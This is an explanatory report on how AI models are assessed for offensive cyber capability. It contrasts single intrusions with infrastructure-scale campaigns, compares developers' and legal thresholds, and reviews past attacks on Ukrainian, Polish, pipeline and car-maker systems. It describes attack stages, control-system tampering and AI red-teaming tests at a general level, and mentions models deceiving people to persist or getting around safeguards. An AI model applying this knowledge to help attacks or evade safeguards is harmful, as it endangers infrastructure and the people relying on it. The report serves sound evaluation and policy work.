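# Single intrusions and infrastructure-scale campaigns as targets of AI cyber capability assessment

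## Intrusions, campaigns and the systems they target

AI developers and governments test new AI models to find out whether someone could use them to cause severe harm through computers. These are mostly large language models, which can write code and, when connected to the right software, act as agents that run commands and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of this testing measures how well a model breaks into computers, but strong results alone do not show whether the model could help someone black out a region.

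Developers usually aim to prevent the harms of infrastructure-scale campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes cyber testing as a way to gather evidence on whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or cause widespread economic damage. Most of its members have published a capability threshold for cyber attacks, which states what a model must be able to do before the developer applies stronger safeguards. An assessor who has only seen a model break into one network needs further argument to conclude that it could help cause harm on that scale.

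### Single intrusions and infrastructure-scale campaigns

A single intrusion is unauthorised access to one organisation's system or network, regardless of what the intruder does next. An infrastructure-scale campaign is a planned set of cyber operations meant to disrupt essential services or cause very large economic damage.

Two invented cases show the difference between a single intrusion and an infrastructure-scale campaign. In the first, someone gets an employee's password at a furniture wholesaler, logs in to the company's file server and copies the customer records. The company takes the server offline, restores it from a backup and spends a month writing to its customers. In the second, five water utilities in neighbouring counties lose service in the same week. Each utility has its own network, staff and make of pump controller. The attackers had to enter all five networks, find the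 machines the water supply depends on and work out what to do to them. They also had to keep their access until the chosen week, even as some of the utilities noticed odd logins and changed passwords.

The water case involves about five intrusions like the one in the wholesaler case, and it also requires persistence, which means keeping access and working towards a goal over a long period despite detection, repairs and setbacks. It requires multi-target coordination, which means running operations against many organisations so that their effects add up or coincide. The attacker also needs to know how a water supply works, which can't be learned by practising on file servers.

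Security specialists use "intrusion" and "campaign" more loosely. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) counts any attempt to gain access, successful or not, as an intrusion, and calls the whole operation against a defending organisation a campaign. *Campaigns*, in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, uses "campaign" for any group of intrusions over a given period with common targets and objectives. By either definition, a year of quiet spying on one ministry is a campaign, but it is infrastructure-scale only if the spies are preparing to cut off services or do economic damage on a very large scale.

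Attackers who break into only one company are still running an infrastructure-scale campaign if they plan for the resulting failure to cascade through other infrastructure. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency, describes a cascade that starts when the radio network a power company uses to monitor and control its transmission lines fails. The company loses control of that part of the grid and can no longer monitor it. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches water treatment plants, refineries and pipelines.

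Not every campaign of this size involves industrial equipment. The Frontier Model Forum lists destructive attacks on critical infrastructure among the worst outcomes that developers might plan for, but it also lists significant economic damage from data breaches, which can happen entirely on office computers.

### The stages of an attack

Most attacks follow a rough sequence. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple version with four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. That is, attackers look around, get in, spread out and do what they came to do.

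Reconnaissance means collecting information about the target. Useful sources include staff profiles on social media, scans that reveal which software a company runs, and questions its technicians have posted on support forums.

An intruder may gain first access by sending an email with a malicious attachment, logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw, often an old one that the company has not fixed. More capable attackers sometimes use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, but the NCSC observes that attackers of every level often try off-the-shelf tools first.

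The first machine intruders enter may not be the one they want, so they then move through the network. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can scan for other machines and take them over while trying not to trigger monitoring. Capable intruders also set up several channels back to their own computers, as Assante and Lee describe, so that losing one does not end the operation.

In the last stage, the intruder achieves the goal. The wholesaler's intruder copied files. Other intruders redirect payments or wipe the operating system from every computer in the building.

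Specialists call an ordered list like this a kill chain, a military term that analysts at Lockheed Martin brought into computer security in 2011. But a persistent attacker may repeat the stages several times, and some attackers skip stages, for instance when a factory has connected its control equipment directly to the internet. MITRE ATT&CK's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the catalogue lists attackers' tactics in no fixed order because goals change during an operation and a given intrusion may not include every tactic.

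Even a simplified chain shows an assessor which part of an attack a test covers and helps identify bottlenecks, the steps that are scarce, slow or costly enough to limit how often the whole attack succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks at every stage and concentrate safeguards on them. For example, a model that finds zero-days on demand might help attackers far more than one that writes phishing emails, which adds little if attackers already have all the convincing emails they can use.

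### Information technology and operational technology

The wholesaler's file server is part of its information technology (IT), the computers and networks that store and process data. A water utility also has IT, including email, billing and file servers, along with operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

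The control loop is the core of an OT system. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want, and sends a command to an actuator, the device that acts on the physical process, here a pump. The loop then repeats. According to NIST, each cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

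The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs instructions loaded by the plant's engineers and can manage the pump with hardly any human involvement. Operators use a display, called a human-machine interface, to monitor the process and change set points and other controller settings. An attacker who tampers with the PLC can change what the pump does. One who tampers with the display can make operators believe that the tank is full while it runs dry, or trick them into doing the damage themselves. Some hazardous processes also have a safety system, often independent of the ordinary controls, with its own sensors and logic. It forces the process into a safe state when a reading passes a limit.

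According to NIST, protecting data comes first in IT, and a reboot is usually acceptable. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process. Staff may have to schedule an OT outage days or weeks ahead, so security fixes arrive slowly. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical IT, and some of it has no encryption or password protection.

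Operational technology (OT) used to be isolated from other systems and ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols. Owners have since adopted standard computers and operating systems and connected their plants to the corporate network, so an intruder who compromises a billing computer may be able to reach the systems that control the pumps. Skill at attacking IT will therefore help a model get partway into a modern utility's systems.

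### Access and physical effect

An intruder who controls the operator display at one of the five water utilities can press every button on it. But they may still not know which buttons, in which order, would cut off the town's water for a week, and which would only trip an alarm and bring out an engineer.

Assante and Lee built their account of industrial attacks around this gap. They divide an attack into two stages. The first is the intrusion, including the search for information inside the network, which an ordinary company would call a breach. In the second, the attackers develop a method for the particular plant, test it on similar or identically configured equipment, and then deliver it and carry out the attack. To produce a predictable physical effect, they must learn the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the design of the safety system. A long time may pass between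 the stages, and defenders have little chance of noticing the preparation because attackers normally do it away from the plant, using data they have already stolen.

In their 2022 advisory *Control System Defense: Know the Opponent*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explain that attackers first choose a target and an intended effect, then gather intelligence on the control system, and may buy comparable equipment to practise on a mock-up. Defenders also need to understand the physical process. According to NIST, understanding the possible physical effects often requires operational technology (OT) experts to consult experts in the physical domain involved, which for a water utility would mean people who know about pressure, flow and treatment.

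How much of this an attacker needs depends on their goal. Assante and Lee judge that disabling a control system is significantly easier than manipulating the process in a planned way or keeping the ability to strike again. Even a routine scan of an OT network may accidentally cause communication cards to fail. Safety systems should prevent the worst outcomes, but NSA and CISA warn that lesser damage may be enough for the attacker, and that someone who manipulates several parts of a plant at once may get past the protection. They also think that the knowledge has become easier to obtain as plants adopt commodity IT, and that groups with limited means can often buy second-hand control systems.

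*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, describes a recent series of attacks in which intruders reached programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water, energy and government sites, altered the controllers' logic and falsified operator displays. Only a few of these intrusions caused operational disruption and financial loss. A test that ends when the model gains control of a PLC would give them all the same score, whether or not they caused disruption or loss.

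### The kinds of test

Assessors can choose from five main kinds of test. The cheapest is a set of multiple-choice or open-ended knowledge questions about security. Anyone can repeat it on the next model and compare the scores. But the questions may have been in a model's training data, and once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable.

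A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. The model works as an agent in an isolated environment with real hacking tools, and its answer is easy to check. The task is easier than a real attack because the testers tell the model exactly what to look for. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its report on testing an Anthropic model, that even expert-level tasks test particular skills in isolation. Real attackers have to chain together dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network.

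A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack, from reconnaissance to the final goal. Testers can fill it with different types of machine and realistic security controls. Many ranges contain no defenders, though, and those that the AI Security Institute used in April 2026 also did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Success on such a range is weak evidence that a model could breach a hardened target, meaning one that is patched, well configured and built to resist attack.

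Scores on ranges and capture-the-flag tasks also depend on how much help the testers give the model through tools, instructions and extra training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no common standard for this, so two companies' results may not be comparable.

In expert red-teaming, security professionals work directly with the model. They might ask it to find a flaw, write an exploit or draft a deceptive message, and they follow up on surprising responses. This can reveal abilities that nobody thought to write a test for, but the results depend heavily on who the experts are and how much time they have.

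A controlled trial measures how well people perform with a model's help, while the other tests mainly measure the model itself. Researchers give one group the model and another group only existing resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well each performs the same security task. The difference is an estimate of uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with a model's help than with the other tools they have. This estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Novices with a model may do far better than novices with nothing, but only slightly better than novices with a search engine and free hacking tools.

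## Reading a cyber threshold: the harm it names and the capability it names

Before choosing among these tests, an assessor has to read the framework or law that the results will inform. Most of these documents contain both a harm definition and a capability threshold, which are easy to confuse. The harm definition sets how much damage counts, in deaths, money or lost services.

Once the assessor has identified the harm and the capability, they can check whether the capability would help someone cause the harm, and whether a model below the threshold could also help cause it. If the capability would not help, a developer may treat a model as a danger to the power grid because it is good at finding flaws in web browsers. If a model below the threshold could help, a developer may release it without extra safeguards even though it would be of real use to people planning to cut off a region's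 water.

### OpenAI's harm definition and its two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm, in a footnote on the first page, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

A model reaches High, the lower cyber threshold, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". That includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model.

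The upper threshold, Critical, also has two branches. In the first, the model can, with no human help, find and develop working zero-day exploits at every level of severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw.) In the second, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

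OpenAI describes the harm behind each threshold in a neighbouring column of the same table, while the thresholds themselves don't mention deaths, dollars or lost services. For High, OpenAI is concerned that automation would increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. For Critical, it is concerned that one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI presents both as possibilities, and the table doesn't give the steps between a working exploit and thousands of casualties.

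A model can meet either threshold without being able to cause severe harm, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. It describes High capabilities as significantly increasing existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as bringing a meaningful risk of a new route. In the case of the five water utilities, a Critical model might well get the attackers into all five networks, but they would still have to learn what each plant's pumps do and stay inside until the chosen week.

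Because the threshold's two conditions are joined by "or", a model can reach Critical by writing exploits, without ever having run an operation against an organisation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the company now considered its Astra model Critical, confirms that either condition is enough.

OpenAI addresses part of what a campaign needs separately from its cyber thresholds. Its framework classes "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a research category, an area that OpenAI studies but has not set High and Critical levels for. Long-range autonomy is close to persistence, which the framework describes as the ability to see through an attack of the High kind, including by deceiving people when necessary. Neither cyber threshold mentions persistence, and the table's entry for High cyber capability brings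 it up only as an added danger in models that could get around OpenAI's own safeguards.

The second check is harder to settle. A model might be bad at finding flaws but know water treatment thoroughly and be able to keep track of stolen passwords at five utilities for months. It would not meet the first branch of Critical, and quite possibly not the second. But the two examples in High follow the word "including", so an assessor could argue that the model removes some other bottleneck, such as a shortage of attackers who understand pumps.

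In practice the tests may not detect this. The imagined model would do badly on both tests that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of an earlier family of models, links to the High threshold. One is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and the other, CVE-Bench, requires the model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications.

All this wording may change. OpenAI repeated the Critical threshold unchanged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would revise the framework to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

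### Thresholds at five other developers

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to do so. The cyber threshold, "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", does not list specific skills.

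Google's threshold includes the harm in its definition, so any model that meets it passes the first check. But no particular test result satisfies the wording, so an assessor needs a complete argument linking test scores to damage before saying whether a model has reached this level.

Google also gives no figure for "severe", so two assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. For some other risks, Google has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe, and it gives no figure for that either. Google tests models against attack scenarios it has developed for each risk, but the framework doesn't list the cyber scenarios.

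The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its member companies' thresholds as of mid-February 2026. Amazon's is the narrowest. It applies when a model gives a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough help to discover new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation, and it does not specify what the person then does.

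Meta has three thresholds, which the Forum classes as outcomes. The first is the automated compromise of one well-protected corporate environment, for example one that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication. This matches the earlier definition of a single intrusion almost exactly. The second is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them. Large damage appears only in the third, which covers fraud and scams at scale, and these need not involve breaking into anything.

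Microsoft defines four levels. At Low, the model can do little more than gather public information, and at Medium it can partly automate simple tasks such as picking out targets for phishing. At High, it can meaningfully help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". At Critical, it can help a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or help a well-resourced expert run new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Infrastructure appears in the definition of High but not in that of Critical. Microsoft may assume that a Critical model would also help with infrastructure attacks, but an assessor would need evidence for that.

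Anthropic's entry in the Forum's table is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding chains of zero-days, writing complex malware or running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. "Destructive" indicates a kind of harm but not its size. The entry also reflects an older policy. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 eleven days after the Forum's report, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Assessments of Anthropic models today should use the version in force.

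The table below sorts these thresholds by what they name. The OpenAI and Google rows are based on those companies' own frameworks, and the rest on the Forum's report. The table leaves out Microsoft's two lower levels.

| What the threshold names | Developer and level | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| A technical feat | OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws |
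| | OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| | Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit new high-value flaws |
| | Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromises one well-protected corporate environment |
| | Meta, Cyber 2 | Exploits critical zero-days before defenders can fix them |
| | Microsoft, Critical | Helps a novice exploit major flaws, or an expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
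| Infrastructure or large damage | Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Adds to expected harm at severe scale |
| | Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams |
| Both | Microsoft, High | Helps with disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example through zero-days |
| | Anthropic (February 2026) | Enhances or automates destructive attacks, for example through zero-days or hard-to-detect intrusions |

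Six of the ten thresholds name only a technical feat. The two in the last group need careful reading because each pairs a harm that is hard to test with examples that are much easier to test. A developer could measure how well a model finds zero-days, which Microsoft gives as an example, and treat the result as a measure of the risk to infrastructure.

### Where the companies agree

The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus forming around two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an entire attack without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, because a model that can find them is no longer limited to known ways into a system.

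The Forum's case for worrying about autonomous attacks is partly about scale. Human attackers run out of time and staff, while an autonomous system could work around the clock against many targets at once. Scale is probably the best reason to think a technical capability could lead to very large damage, but it helps some kinds of campaign more than others. A thousand separate break-ins add up when attackers want to extort money from as many companies as possible. Cutting off a region's water depends more on which utilities are breached and when, so five well-chosen and well-timed break-ins would be worth more than a thousand at random firms.

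The Forum acknowledges that it is still an open question how uplift would lead to harm. Many novices might each do a little more damage until defenders can't keep up, or one group might use the uplift to carry out a single huge attack. The same threshold wording can cover both cases, but an assessor would need different evidence for each. In the case of many novices, the assessor would want trials with novices and some estimate of how many people would attempt attacks. For a single group, it would make more sense to test whether the model adds anything to what experts can already do.

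Most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Forum observes that they generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. The expert branch of Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum suggests that highly skilled groups might be less of a worry because they may get less immediate value from the models and may pay more attention to international norms.

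Capability thresholds are a compromise between what matters, which is harm, and what a developer can measure. The Forum compares them with three alternatives. A developer could limit risk itself, as a probability or an expected loss, but nobody can yet estimate those figures reliably for future attacks. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. Thresholds based on outcomes link a model directly to real harm, but they require realistic and complete scenarios, which are difficult to write. The Forum suggests combining methods, with computing power as a first filter and then a comparison with a reference model.

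That is a reasonable defence of thresholds like OpenAI's and Amazon's. Developers can't test a model by letting it black out a region, and if they waited for proof of severe harm, they would act too late. But this defence only justifies treating the technical feat as a warning sign, and how good a sign it is depends on whether the feat is a real bottleneck for the harm.

### Legal definitions and the single incident

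Laws set much lower thresholds for harm. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the baseline requirements of several AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The harms the framework covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

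The dollar figure in the Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher. The top cyber tier in the legal document nevertheless has the same two branches as Critical, nearly word for word, and the middle tier borrows most of High. OpenAI acknowledges that it may define catastrophic risk differently in the two documents. But if it uses the same technical feats to mark a billion dollars of harm in one and hundreds of billions in the other, it can't have derived those feats from the size of the harm. An assessor therefore needs a separate argument linking the feats to each figure.

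The term "single incident" is especially hard to apply to campaigns. If attackers get into one power company and the failure cascades across a region, costing $1.5 billion, that is one incident on any reading. If a group instead uses the same model to break into 3,000 firms over a year, costing each $500,000, the total is also $1.5 billion. That total exceeds the legal figure only if the whole campaign counts as one incident, because each break-in alone falls far below it.

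The water utilities fall in between. One group planned all five attacks and timed them for the same week, so an assessor could fairly call them one incident. The case for one incident would be weaker if the attacks came three months apart, even with the same planners and losses. It would be stronger if the attacks used a shared software flaw or one piece of malware that spread by itself. The phrase doesn't specify which of these links count, so an assessor should choose a counting rule before looking at any results, and state it.

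How an assessor reads the threshold affects which tests are worth running. On the narrow reading, the main danger is an enormously damaging attack on one organisation, so the assessor would test a model's skill with industrial equipment and its understanding of how failures spread. On the broad reading, the assessor would also need to test whether the model can run many operations at once.

The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, so losses from many victims could be counted together. But OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if its severe harms are felt immediately or become inevitable because no workable remedy exists. A year of medium-sized extortion attacks doesn't fit that description very well, although OpenAI does associate a growing volume of existing kinds of attack with its High capability threshold.

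The monetary part of the threshold is also ambiguous. "Property damages or losses" plainly covers a wrecked generator, but may not cover wages and sales lost while a town has no water. In a long outage, those could be most of the cost.

The same OpenAI document, which also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, gives no figures in its description of cyber offence. The description covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems", by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can have. Its examples range from automated discovery of flaws to "attack scaling". This is a mixed definition, like Microsoft's High, and it leaves the assessor to decide what counts as "large-scale".

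Campaigns appear in the legal document, mostly in its column of examples. For the middle tier, OpenAI lists long-running stealthy campaigns and consistent operations that spread damage or avoid discovery. For the top tier, it lists campaigns that the model directs by itself. Even the lowest tier includes requests for help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model's tier depends on how much its help adds to what attackers can already do and how much of the work it does alone, so helping with a campaign isn't enough by itself to put a model in a high tier.

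*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws resemble the companies' wording partly because they drew on it, so they aren't independent support for it.

### The words that decide what gets tested

A developer has to turn "hardened", "critical systems", "significant" and "end-to-end" into actual tests, and it has a lot of freedom in doing so.

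The word "hardened" can describe a product or an organisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report ties one test, an internal exercise called VulnLMP, to the Critical threshold. In it, the model spends long periods looking for flaws in widely used software, including browsers, with access to the source code. When OpenAI assessed Astra, the hardened targets it described were a browser and an operating system. Both are hard targets, but they are products that anyone can download and study at leisure, whereas a hardened organisation has staff watching its logs and a network that outsiders can't see.

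Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 report, the word describes a practice network with antivirus software on every machine and some outdated protocols switched off, a far lower bar than a modern browser. The High threshold adds "reasonably" without explaining it. Meta's "best practice" is similarly vague, and the Forum reports limited consensus on what best practice in security is.

"Critical systems" could mean software that many people depend on, or it could mean the equipment that runs a power grid. OpenAI's choice of targets fits the first meaning, while its stated worry about industrial systems fits the second. An old pump controller without a password is critical to the town that depends on it, but it is not hardened. Read strictly, the first branch of Critical excludes such equipment because it requires systems that are both hardened and critical. The threshold also gives no number for "many".

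Companies qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift meets that description. The baseline matters just as much as the adjective. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools. If those include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little, and attackers' capabilities could grow substantially over several models without any one of them providing material uplift.

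Google avoids this by using a world without generative AI as its baseline. But when it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can already do, so the baseline moves at that stage. To decide which risks to track, OpenAI asks whether attackers could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.

The meaning of the remaining term, "end-to-end", depends on what counts as the end. OpenAI applies it to operations, strategies and exploits, which have different endpoints. An exploit is complete when the attacker's code runs on the target machine. In the Astra assessment, the model built a complete exploit chain that could run commands on the underlying computer once a single web file was opened in the browser. An operation against a company would continue through the network to the files or accounts the attacker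 wants. Against an industrial target, that may complete only the first of the two stages that Assante and Lee describe, leaving the work on the physical process still to be done. A result reported as "end-to-end" is useful to an assessor only if they know which endpoint the testers meant.

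## How past attacks caused infrastructure-scale harm

Past attackers have caused widespread harm in three ways. Some took control of industrial equipment and switched it off. Others damaged a company's information technology (IT) so badly that the company stopped work, even though they left its industrial equipment alone. One group hid destructive code in an update to accounting software, and the code spread around the world by itself.

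Five attacks between 2015 and 2025 cover all three routes. For each attack, an assessor will want to know how the attackers got in, how long they stayed, how many organisations they entered, what they had to know about operational technology (OT) and how much the damage cost. That cost can be compared with $1 billion, from the legal definition OpenAI uses, and $100 billion, the lowest possible reading of "hundreds of billions" in its Preparedness Framework.

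### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. US investigators based that account on interviews with staff because they could not review the technical evidence themselves. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

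The attackers got into the Ukrainian power companies by ordinary means. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes emails to office staff with Word and Excel files attached. The files prompted staff to enable macros, small programs inside the document, and those who did so installed the attackers' malware. The analysts saw no exploit code anywhere in the incident. The attackers stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password, to cross from the office network to the control network.

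The attackers had been inside the distributors' networks for more than six months before the blackout. Each of the three distributors ran a different control system, and the attackers had to learn to operate all of them. They also wrote malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the converters that pass commands to substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. This work belongs to the second stage of Assante and Lee's model.

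On the day of the attack, several people working remotely caused the outage directly by using the control software to open circuit breakers, which took at least 27 substations offline. Most of their other actions slowed the repair. They wiped computers, loaded the malicious firmware so that dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely, and set some backup power supplies to cut out. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The distributors switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but they were still running under constraints months later.

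SANS and E-ISAC consider the attackers' greatest strength to be their long reconnaissance and their ability to synchronise an attack across several sites, rather than any tool they used. The blackout therefore required OT knowledge, persistence and multi-target coordination, the three skills that distinguish a campaign from a single intrusion.

SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the power system as low, because only a small share of Ukraine's electricity users lost power, and only for a few hours. There is no good estimate of what the blackout cost, but to reach $1 billion, it would have had to cost more than $4,400 for every customer who lost power, which is hard to believe for such a short outage.

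The attackers also entered three other Ukrainian organisations, some of them in other critical sectors, but did not affect their operations. Counting successful intrusions would give this group a score of six, although only three of those intrusions cut power.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites in 2025

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers in Poland. It was snowing and very cold. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

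At each farm, a firewall had a remote-login page that was open to the internet and required only a password. Operators in this industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have opened many farms. Inside, the attackers found controllers and communication devices that still had their factory passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware onto one make of controller and deleted the files on another. They also reset the communication devices and gave them unreachable network addresses, which slowed the repair.

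Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but they went on generating electricity. The attackers might have been able to use their access to interrupt generation too. CERT Polska calculates that even losing all 30 sites together would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The attack on three companies in Ukraine was probably harder than the attack on thirty farms. The farms had the same make of firewall and similar equipment, so the attackers could repeat one method, and they had automated at least some of the work. The attackers in Ukraine had to learn a new control system at each company. An assessor who only counts targets would rank the difficulty of these two operations in the wrong order.

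Intruders had been in the large heat plant much longer, with the first signs dating from March 2025. In July, someone copied the plant's whole database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out the December attack, although the earlier intruders' interest in industrial systems suggests that it did. On 29 December, the attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software stopped the wiping on more than 100 machines. They altered their malware slightly and tried again the same day, but failed again. If one group was responsible throughout, it had access for nine months before an attack that did very little damage.

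The attackers used a different wiping script at the manufacturer, which seems to have been a target of opportunity. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote the script's central function. The function overwrites only part of each file, apparently to save time, but the way it does this makes it much slower than overwriting the whole file.

The attackers also hit a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people. Its staff blamed the trouble on a maintenance contractor's mistake, and investigators took more than three months to establish what had happened. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers used a mobile router at a wind farm they had already compromised to enter a private cellular network run by the electricity distributor. On that network they found a controller belonging to the heat plant, again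 with its factory password, and through it they reached the plant's control systems. The attack came only 11 days after their first scans of the cellular network.

The attackers then switched the plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to stop mode and set passwords so that staff could not restart them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

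The attackers needed enough OT knowledge to recognise the controllers, use their protocol and choose commands that would stop them. They did not need to understand steam turbines, and even their OT knowledge had gaps, since they tried to reach several motor drives through the wrong network port. The case fits Assante and Lee's judgement that disabling a control system is much easier than making a process do something specific. It also shows that disabling has limits, because staff with good backups can undo it in hours.

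The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior Polish minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings on the grid make a general blackout look less likely than the minister suggested, though the figure matches the number of people who rely on the larger plant for heat. The Record also reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

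The Polish attacks probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To reach that total, the damage would have had to average about $30 million at each of the 33 sites, and the attackers mostly broke controllers and network equipment. But money is a poor measure of these attacks, because people might have died if the heat had failed for several days in that weather. Both of OpenAI's harm definitions count deaths as well as dollars.

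### Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover

In May 2021, criminals attacked the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, with ransomware. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals had logged in about a week earlier with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for several days.

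The shutdown led to short-lived gasoline shortages in the southeastern United States, according to *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. The attackers needed no OT knowledge because the owner shut down the 5,500-mile pipeline. To stop it through its pumps and valves, they would have had to study the controls for weeks or months.

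Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million (Times News, 2022), less than half a percent of $1 billion. The shortages must have cost other people far more, but how much more is uncertain. Most of the fuel still arrived, but late, and the time drivers spent queuing is difficult to price. GAO cites the case as a sign of the potential for catastrophic losses, but without a reliable total, an assessor shouldn't count it as a billion-dollar attack.

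The cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, is much better estimated. The attack began in late August 2025 and affected the company's internal IT. JLR shut down its systems, and its factories stopped. UK production was halted for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, and suppliers had their orders cancelled or delayed. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by severity, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It believes this was the most economically damaging cyber event in Britain.

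That figure is a modelled estimate, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre published in October 2025, before production had fully recovered, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Most of the loss is output that JLR and its suppliers never produced. The centre warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had also significantly damaged OT, so its central estimate is roughly the cost of an attack on IT alone. The estimate covers only the United Kingdom, although JLR factories in Brazil, China, India and Slovakia also stopped work.

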